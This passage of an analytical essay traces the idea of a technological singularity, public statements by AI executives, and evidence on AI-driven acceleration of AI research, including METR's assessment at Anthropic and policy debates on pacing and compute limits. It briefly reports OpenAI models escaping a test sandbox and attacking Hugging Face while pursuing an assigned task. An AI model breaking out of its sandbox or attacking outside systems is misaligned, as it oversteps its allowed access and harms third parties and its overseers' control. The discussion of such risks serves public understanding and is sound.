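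If Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument is right, the company should probably go ahead, because a model does little good or harm until someone deploys it. That is reasonable for a model that stays in a secure laboratory until its release. But a model may have serious effects before then, because companies use new models internally to speed up the development of better ones, and the break-ins that Christiano described suggest that their laboratories are not secure enough to stop a thief from copying a model.

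Slow institutions can even be a reason to slow AI development. If courts and hospitals take decades to adapt while capabilities improve every few months, people can narrow the gap by reforming institutions or delaying the technology. Kapoor and colleagues concentrate on reform, but they accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in his newsletter Import AI (2026), writing that slowing AI down to give humanity more time would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done elegantly. He saw no prospect of that without a coordinated global slowdown, and otherwise expected development to continue at "breakneck" speed.

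## How the singularity is used in argument

Clark made that remark in a May 2026 issue of Import AI whose title also included the phrase "a singularity story". By then "singularity" was common in arguments about the speed of AI progress. Some people use it to say that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, so careful people should build it first. Others use it to argue for stopping, or for staying calm. People can use the word for such different arguments because it has gained at least three meanings since the 1950s.

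### Where the word came from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his friend John von Neumann, who had died the year before. He recalled a conversation about ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The worry in the preceding sentence, also quoted in New Savanna's *Redefining the Coming Singularity* (2017), is that humanity might lose interest in science, and neither sentence mentions thinking machines. The term comes from mathematics. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical text that shares its title with an essay by Amodei, it refers to the point where a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity.

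The statistician I. J. Good connected the idea to machines in 1965, though he called the event an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". People would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument does not depend on when such a machine is built, though he thought, wrongly, that somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century.

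The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He quoted both Ulam and Good, and complained that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential, and thought it might come from computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it was "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". As partial evidence, he noted that fellow science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". He also rejected Good's hope of a docile machine, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the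 tools of rabbits.

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word popular and put the merger of humans and machines at the centre of the idea. Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029. He has said that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. His latest book, which AP (2025) quotes, puts the gain at a millionfold. In 2010 he rated his past forecasts 86 percent accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower.

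The singularity can mean a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, a runaway process of self-improvement, or a merger with machines. These meanings are less compatible than people assume. If Kurzweil can say what people will be like in 2045, and by what factor they will have improved, then the singularity is not the limit on prediction that Vinge describes. The runaway self-improvement Good describes might also be fairly predictable, if the machine kept doing what its owners asked. Someone can expect that process to happen and still think the merger is a fantasy.

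### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it. The image therefore implies both that it is too late to turn back and that things still feel normal.

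Altman's event horizon image implies that AI progress can no longer be stopped and that passing the point of no return feels ordinary. He supports the second claim by noting that robots are not walking the streets, people still die of disease, and most users quickly got over their amazement at ChatGPT. For the first, he gives reasons to expect progress to continue: the hardest scientific insights are behind us, scientists report being two or three times as productive, and large sums are being invested in data centres. He also calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he says this differs from a system rewriting its own code without human help. None of this shows that companies or governments could not stop if they chose to. The image also omits that anyone who crosses a black hole's event horizon is destroyed at the singularity inside.

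Later in the essay, Altman writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This is a fair description of exponential growth. Something that grows by the same percentage every year looks equally steep from every point on the curve, relative to its size at that point, so it has no moment of takeoff and never reaches a mathematical singularity. Altman uses the word without the break in progress that it originally described. Fortune (2025) reported that the essay's opening claim caused a heated argument on social media, and suggested that new research might support it.

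His dated forecasts have held up well so far. He expected agents that do real cognitive work in 2025 and systems with novel insights in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge, which Mowshowitz reported in November 2026, easily meets the second forecast. The claim that progress would be smooth has held up less well, since by September 2026 Amodei was describing progress as drastically faster than before the summer.

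Calling the singularity "gentle" assumes more than a steady pace. One assumption is that people can adapt to "almost anything". Altman's example is a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago, who would think most modern jobs were fake. People did adapt to the loss of farm work, but they moved into work that machines could not do, and nothing more intelligent than they were was competing for it. The past also looks flat only to people who survived to look back on it.

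The larger assumption is that somebody will solve alignment. Altman puts this first in what he calls the best path forward, followed by cheap superintelligence for everyone. The gentle future therefore depends on solving a problem that the essay treats as unsolved. The essay ends with a wish, "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for sharing his thinking, then accused him of trying to convince people that everything will be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) put the readership of Altman's essay at nearly 600,000 and took its thesis to be that AI is "all upside". That is a bit unfair, since Altman writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, that "some things will go really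 wrong", and that a small misalignment multiplied across hundreds of millions of users could do a lot of harm. He expects society to learn from such mistakes and adapt.

Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* reads the essay more sympathetically, as public relations for a worried country. It cites Pew research in which 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts, and guesses that Altman saw a need to change the conversation. On this reading, he makes radical change easier to accept by presenting superintelligence as "inevitable but incremental". Readers who accept that description have little left to decide except how to adjust.

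### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Thirteen months later, Altman went further. In an episode of the podcast Relentless released on 25 July 2026, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment." *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) reports that he and his colleagues used to discuss it at lunch "in a very not-serious way". He said he had been waiting for it his whole life and thought it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He also called some other companies' visions "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them.

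Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Many people therefore took his remark as a comment on the attack, and he was replying to a post that mentioned it. But he had been saying much the same since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Hassabis had said in May that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity", while Amodei preferred to speak of "the AI exponential". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up".

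The analyst Brian Jackson thought the attack proved little. He said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that escaping a sandbox is one part of what people mean by the singularity, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

Riemer and Peter (2026), two professors at the University of Sydney, made the most detailed case against Altman in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They take Vinge's definition to require a machine that improves itself repeatedly and exceeds human intelligence, and they argue that current models do neither. A language model's weights are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making it smarter takes another training run, which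 people have to start. They also say "there is no single ladder" of intelligence for humans and AI to climb, because AI far outperforms people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can manage.

The point about fixed weights is weaker than it looks, because Good's machine only had to design a better successor, not rewrite itself. AI that does the research for the next training run would count. The professors have a stronger point when they say that people still run the loop. Axios also noted in August that humans were choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computers. The missing ladder matters less to Good's definition than to everyday talk of machines "catching up". His machine has to surpass people at everything, so one with great strengths and childish weaknesses does not yet meet the definition.

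Riemer and Peter also object that describing an agent as "going rogue" helps OpenAI, because it blames the technology and excuses the engineers whose sandbox had a hole in it. This objection holds whatever one thinks about the singularity. A company that announces a new era days after its own security failure gives reporters a bigger story to cover than the failure.

The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as saying that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and he expects no singularity this decade. In the same article, Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but says that current models do not keep learning, so using them is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He adds that people might cross the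 line without noticing, as one crosses an event horizon. If so, people cannot confirm or refute Altman's claim by looking for visible change. Quiroz-Gutierrez sees a similar problem in the gradual version, since each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

On 6 December 2026 Altman said on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In June 2025 he had said it was past the event horizon, the point of no return, and in July 2026 that it was inside the singularity. The December statement contradicts the earlier two unless he had changed what he meant by the word. In July he seems to have meant that long-promised capabilities were appearing. By December his mood had changed, and he was talking about what lies ahead if AI takes over its own improvement.

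Sam Altman said he was not very confident that developers could "push the button on full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, without something going wrong for people. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Newsweek journalist Tom Sanders (2026) reports that Altman now wants governments to limit how far AI can outstrip human intelligence, so that people can still understand the world and "make good predictions about the future". Altman said this was hard to accept for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He also wants AI labs to agree on limits on how fast AI can improve itself, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*.

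### One image, opposite conclusions

Altman has now used the singularity both to reassure people and to ask for limits. Each conclusion needs a premise beyond the image itself, and speakers often leave that premise unstated.

The oldest conclusion is that AI is inevitable, so the right people should build it first. Vinge supplied most of the argument in 1993, when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Altman added the last step in July 2025, when he told the podcaster Theo Von that if OpenAI did not move quickly, somebody else would. Fortune (2025) paraphrases him as saying that the fate of AI could then slip away from those who thought most about its effects on society.

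The premise about advantage is a prediction of how people will behave, and believing it helps make it true, because companies that believe the prediction will hurry. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, recognises this effect in predictions of catastrophe, calling the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Yet in the same essay he describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", without asking whether saying so helps make it inevitable.

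Even if somebody is bound to build superintelligence this century, it could still arrive thirty years later than it otherwise would, so inevitability is no objection to a pause. The last step, in which a company concludes that it should build superintelligence itself, has a separate problem, because only one company can be the most careful. The physicist Max Tegmark, who as president of the Future of Life Institute helped to organise the 2023 letter, told AP that the heads of the four big American AI companies sound like prophets with four versions of one gospel, in which AI is so dangerous "that I have to do it and nobody else". At least three of them must be wrong about that. Vinge did not take this last step. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which may be unstoppable once it starts, but said people still choose the "initial conditions".

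Some critics think claims of inevitability are mainly a way of holding power. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) object that executives present AGI as the inevitable goal of technology when the term has no precise meaning. They argue the vagueness helps companies collect billions, some of it public money, without being accountable for results. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that forecasts by people like Altman and Musk are "politics masked as predictions" that present the builders as humanity's reluctant guardians and draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as a warehouse worker whose every movement an algorithm dictates. O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but put its strongest duties on makers of very large models.

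That explanation does not fit everyone who has called the singularity inevitable, since Vinge was a professor with no AI company to promote.

People who want to stop AI development argue from the unpredictability of the singularity. If nobody can predict what happens after it, nobody can show that reaching it is safe, and those who put the burden of proof on developers will conclude that developers should wait. Altman's December remarks are a mild form of this argument. But the unpredictability covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so someone who says that all models fail beyond the singularity cannot also be nearly certain that everyone will die. The argument needs the further premise that mistakes made after the singularity would be irreversible. With that premise, ignorance is a good reason for caution even for someone who thinks the odds are favourable.

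"The Gentle Singularity" gives the third conclusion, that change is gradual and people should adapt. In Import AI, Clark also starts from steady progress. He says a graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on more than 40 benchmarks, gives him "a sense of vertigo". He concludes that society should start planning, because AI will probably improve much faster than people expect. Gradual progress also gives governments more opportunities to intervene, so it supports the checkpoints in Amodei's pacing plan at least as well as it supports simply adapting.

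### Prophets, converts and a cult

People have compared the singularity to religion for decades, and Kurzweil promises a transformed body and an escape from death. In August 2025 AP asked technologists and scholars why religious language about AI had spread. Kurzweil eventually said yes when asked whether AI was his religion, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the agency that AI "really is godlike". The investor Peter Thiel has argued that AI could help to bring about the Antichrist, and Altman once called it a "magic intelligence in the sky".

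Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, began noticing apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s. It reminded him of early Christianity, in which God promises a new world and a glorious new body to live in it. Kurzweil and others replace God with laws of technological progress. Geraci is surprised by how common the language has become: "What was once very weird is kind of everywhere." He thinks money is part of the reason, because Altman now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is close. He also suspects that people who have given up ordinary religion still want transcendence.

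The science writer John Horgan used to find talk of the singularity funny. In 2008 he was the token sceptic at a Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil and told the audience about an unpleasant drug trip in which he became a godlike cosmic computer. By October 2025 he was frightened. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) gives his reasons as "ChatGPT and Trump". Chatbots had turned out better than he expected, and billionaires who believed in some version of the singularity had become close to a president who was cutting AI regulation. Horgan still considers the idea a pseudoscientific fantasy, so his change of mind was mostly about its influence.

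In January 2026, Amodei complained that some of the "least sensible voices" warning of AI's dangers had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He writes that a backlash followed, the issue became culturally polarised, and by 2025 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. He offers this as his impression, and it may be right, but enormous investment and competition with China also pushed politicians in that direction, and he does not try to separate the causes.

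His own prose shows how hard the advice is to follow. The essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wonders how an alien civilisation survived its technological adolescence, and later calls AI a "rite of passage" that will test humanity as a species. Amodei also compares the document that describes Claude's values to a letter from a dead parent, "sealed until adulthood", in a passage that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reprints. He would presumably answer that he objects to calling for extreme measures without evidence, and that a metaphor does no harm. But he did list religious and science-fictional language among the faults.

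### Does a resemblance to religion matter?

Some sceptics treat the singularity's resemblance to religion as evidence against it. Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen* rejects the singularity "for the same reason I don't believe in Heaven". An enthusiast had once told its author that eating potato chips after the singularity would bring sublime ecstasy, which sounded like the Heaven taught in Sunday school, with better versions of everything people already like. In Edge's *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says the idea has the "earmarks of an urban legend", because it combines a little scientific plausibility with an enjoyably frightening ending. He adds that its famous converts make it hard not to take seriously.

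There is a serious argument behind the jokes. A belief that promises eternal life or badly frightens people will spread whether or not it is true, so its popularity is weak evidence for it. People have also predicted the end of the world as they knew it many times, and they have usually been wrong.

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a published debate with Naam, the futurist George Dvorsky disputes a magazine article that called the singularity a faith-based initiative. He says that technology might really escape people's understanding and control, and that speculative fiction has sometimes predicted the future well. A prediction that resembles the Book of Revelation can still come true, because whether an event happens depends on its causes. Good's argument contains no supernatural claims and no promise of a new body.

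Both answers are partly right. The resemblance to religion is a reason to give little weight to enthusiasm, dread and the number of believers, but it cannot refute arguments that don't depend on them. It therefore counts most against the predicted merger of humans and AI, which believers strongly want but have little evidence for. Tegmark, who fears AI himself, told AP that the scientific case for Kurzweil's vision is "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife". The resemblance counts least against the claim that AI will improve itself, because researchers can measure how much of their own work AI is doing and whether progress is speeding up.

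### How the public understands the word

There is little evidence on what the public thinks "singularity" means. Surveys such as Pew's measure how people feel about AI, not how they understand the term. News organisations define it for their readers in different ways. After Altman's July remark, ABC News explained the singularity as AI that can improve itself, and Fortune as AI that surpasses humans. The Week described it as a point at which people can no longer keep up. In November, Fortune published a package called "Welcome to the Singularity", in which experts discussed whether AI might be conscious and whether people should merge their brains with it.

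Fiction probably reaches more people than any of these. *The Singularity Has Arrived* (2026), in the Australian church magazine Insights, begins its explanation of Altman's claim with *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Transcendence* and *Star Trek*. Someone who knows the word from *Terminator* will hear "we are in the singularity" as terrible news, and may wonder why the head of OpenAI called it awesome. If a pollster asked whether the singularity is near, that person and a reader of Kurzweil would understand the question differently.

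## Whether an intelligence explosion is under way

A company can measure how much AI speeds up its own research, but it is harder to find out whether the speed-up will become self-sustaining. Loose vocabulary leads people to confuse the two. In July, METR (2026) noted that some people speak of recursive self-improvement as soon as better models help at all with improving the next ones, while others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to sustain itself. Recursive self-improvement in the looser sense is already happening, but an intelligence explosion requires the stronger kind.

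### A simple model

Let *A* be the capability of AI. One way to measure it is effective compute, the computing power that goes into training a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose it grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*ᵖ

where *k* sets the starting speed. The exponent *p* combines two effects. Each 1 percent rise in *A* makes research about *h* percent more productive, because better AI gives more help. It also makes the next 1 percent about *d* percent harder to achieve, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. Then *p* = 1 + *h* − *d*, so *p* is above 1 exactly when the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty.

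If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, values chosen to keep the numbers simple, then *A* grows as (1 + 0.1*t*)⁵ for *p* = 0.8, exponentially for *p* = 1, and as 1/(1 − 0.1*t*)⁵ for *p* = 1.2.

| Years | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

When *p* is 1.2, the first 32-fold rise takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. Small changes in *p* make a large difference. At 1.1 the curve diverges only at year twenty, and *A* has risen about a thousandfold by year ten. Yet the three columns are almost the same after two years, so someone living through those years would struggle to tell which curve they were on.

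No real quantity becomes infinite. The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect at once, but developers need time to run experiments and train the next model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each round takes at least a month, there are at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements add up to a finite one. Growth can still be faster than exponential under this limit.

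Practical limits would probably lower *p* long before that. An AI might have an idea in seconds and then wait days for chips to test it. Chips and electricity are limited, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that a shortage of training data could slow the loop. These limits aren't very reassuring by themselves, because growth that levelled off after a thousandfold rise would still have changed the world.

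### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

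METR used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune theirs more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at publicly released models could see a single step up and no lasting change of pace.

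METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thought that other factors had influenced its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, so the doubling may not apply to messier work.

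Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. Rapid progress also attracts investors, and Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public. But METR disclosed the redactions, and its report deserves some extra trust because its team had not expected to find much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies automated AI research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

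Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks it already has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that review.

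### How much faster the researchers are working

Cotra argues that AI must be making individual researchers far more than twice as fast. Effective compute grows through bigger training runs and better algorithms, and researchers mainly contribute the algorithms. If each source had supplied half the growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double total growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

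Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, then labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas have also been getting harder to find while progress has been fast, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. This is weak support for Cotra's estimate, because people tend to judge their own speed-up badly, and METR had criticised a similar Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and framing.

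A sceptic can use the same calculation to argue that if doubling the rate of progress takes ten times the work, returns are diminishing steeply and the next doubling will need far more work still.

### A single jump or a rising curve

In the simple model, the growth rate can double because *k* doubles once, or because *p* is above 1 and the rate keeps climbing. Only the second is an explosion, and the two are hard to tell apart with only a year of data.

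The blogger nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues for a single jump in the pace of progress. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because agents were still too weak. Anthropic's models sped up similarly about a year later, with roughly steady progress before and after. Perhaps Anthropic got the same gain later, in which case *k* rose once at each company and *p* need not have changed.

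METR's staff saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so their view carries weight, but the alternative makes a useful prediction. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that, over the summer, the heaviest-using tenth of them went from about $1,000 of agent use a day to more than $7,000. If progress is faster because of agents, OpenAI's models should show a second acceleration.

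Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes its cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic increased that computing power in proportion to productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli infers that it did from Anthropic's incentives, not from its accounts. The inference matters because a feedback loop that depends on ever more chips would slow down if the chip supply stopped growing.

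Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. People often merge these two conclusions. He thinks the doubling refutes the strongest claims that a lack of computing power makes extra labour useless. Shortages could still appear later, especially if some algorithms work only at larger scales.

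### The sceptics' arguments

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Smith summarises Ramez Naam's case as four objections:

- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less.
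- Keeping up the pace therefore takes exponentially more computing power and money.
- Progress has not yet accelerated.

Naam published these objections in September, and METR's findings contradict the last one, at least for Anthropic. The point about short tasks may also soon be out of date. Anthropic reported that by August AI was completing 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Diminishing returns are the most serious objection, because they bear directly on *p*, and the doubling METR found does not refute them. Naam says that he could be wrong and that researchers need better data.

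The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November with more recent figures. In Smith's account, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude from their economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Rising costs show that *d* is above zero, but they don't rule out an explosion, which depends on whether *h* is larger than *d*.

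Other estimates are close to even. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways AI progress helps research. More capable models can take over more kinds of task, and more efficient ones get more work out of the same chips. If computing power and human labour stay fixed, acceleration can sustain itself only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. Tadepalli finds that capability probably improves fast enough but that efficiency is so close to the threshold that it could fall on either side, and the acceleration occurs in 49 percent of the simulations.

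Economists also disagree about how far labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024 and got different results from each. The data end before AI agents did much research, so they could not have settled the question anyway.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

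Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

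He thinks AI research is even better suited to such models. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories as well as proofs, and there is little evidence so far that AI can supply them. AI companies mostly want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody understands why it works. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. A researcher he knows thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. An AI that tests thousands of combinations of known ideas might find many similar improvements.

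The comparison is good evidence that AI will become an excellent researcher. It is weaker evidence of an explosion, because checking an answer takes much more computing power in AI research. A computer can verify a proof with little computing power, but testing an idea about training may require a run on thousands of chips, because a trick that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Millions of brilliant AI researchers would still have to share the chips. Patel is right that they could choose their experiments better, so the shortage of chips would slow them less than it slows people.

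### What a limit on computing power could do

Many proposals to slow AI would limit computing power, but better algorithms make such limits less effective. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that covered only training runs above that size would have missed those models.

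Kaplan's company prefers capability checkpoints to limits on computing power, so his account suits its policy. But an earlier outside estimate supports his account. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a sixth as many operations in a year and less than a two-hundredth as many in three years. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore allow more capable models every year. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the limit to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

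Even Buterin's emergency cut of 90 to 99 percent in the world's computing power would have only a temporary effect. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, they would make up for a 90 percent cut in about 15 months and a 99 percent cut in about two and a half years.

Those figures would hold only if algorithms kept improving as fast as before, which is doubtful because researchers discover algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on all the computing power a company uses for research would therefore slow algorithmic progress too, and Tadepalli's analysis supports limits of this kind. A limit on only the largest training runs, as Hendrycks proposes, would still let companies run thousands of smaller experiments and find more efficient methods.

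### What each answer would mean for policy

If *p* is clearly below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding chips and researchers. Accelerationists could then argue that a sudden loss of control is unlikely, but they would also have to expect the medicines and growth they want to come more gradually. Evaluators would have time to test each generation of models, which would support the case for pacing. The case for an immediate stop would be weaker but would remain, because a 32-fold rise can still produce dangerous abilities. That danger is partly why Smith thinks the explosion matters less than people suppose.

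If *p* is near 1, growth is fast and steady. A year's delay then moves the whole curve back by a year, no matter when the delay happens, so governments could start with mild measures and tighten them as they learned more.

A value well above 1 gives the strongest argument for stopping early. In the worked example, a government that waited until year nine would have to act within months, because the threefold rise that took two years at the start would then take about ten weeks. Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause would require a developer to stop when progress is fastest. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act. An accelerationist confident that the AI would be safe could draw the opposite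 conclusion, because the benefits would also come sooner.

When *p* is above 1, the same lead in time also becomes a larger lead in capability. In the example, a developer six months ahead of a rival has AI about 1.3 times as capable at year one and 7.6 times as capable by year nine. A company that delays by six weeks on its own might therefore lose little ground to rivals now but a great deal later.

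### Which measurements would settle it

Well-informed people still read the evidence very differently. In Patel's November debate, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

It would be most useful to measure whether the growth rate keeps rising after accounting for extra computing power. Another year at twice the old rate would suggest a single jump, while a rise to three or four times the old rate without a matching increase in chips would suggest that *p* is above 1. Evaluators would need figures from every leading company, including on unreleased models, because a change at Anthropic alone could mean that it was catching up with the others. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other factors he varies combined.

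Companies could also randomly assign research projects to teams with and without the newest model, give both groups the same computing power, and compare what they discover. This experiment would provide much better evidence than asking staff how much faster they think they work. Naam's and Tadepalli's estimates would also improve if companies published how much computing power they use for experiments and how much less they need each year to reach the same performance.

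The companies already hold much of this information. According to Mowshowitz, the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration can last. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for it.

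## The race with China as an argument

A person can accept everything Irving or Christiano says about the danger of AI and still oppose slowing it down, because China might continue and reach advanced AI first. The objection applies to a short delay as well as a long ban, and it is stronger if self-improving AI magnifies small leads. But people who call AI a "race" often assume that China is trying to win the same contest and that the United States would do better by winning than by agreeing with China to slow down.

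### How AI became a race

In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, James Lewis writes that the phrase "arms race" became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors were building ever more powerful warships. It came back with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. In each case, people could tell who was ahead by counting ships or missiles.

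In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030, as CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) recounts. Wired, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal soon ran headlines about a new arms race.

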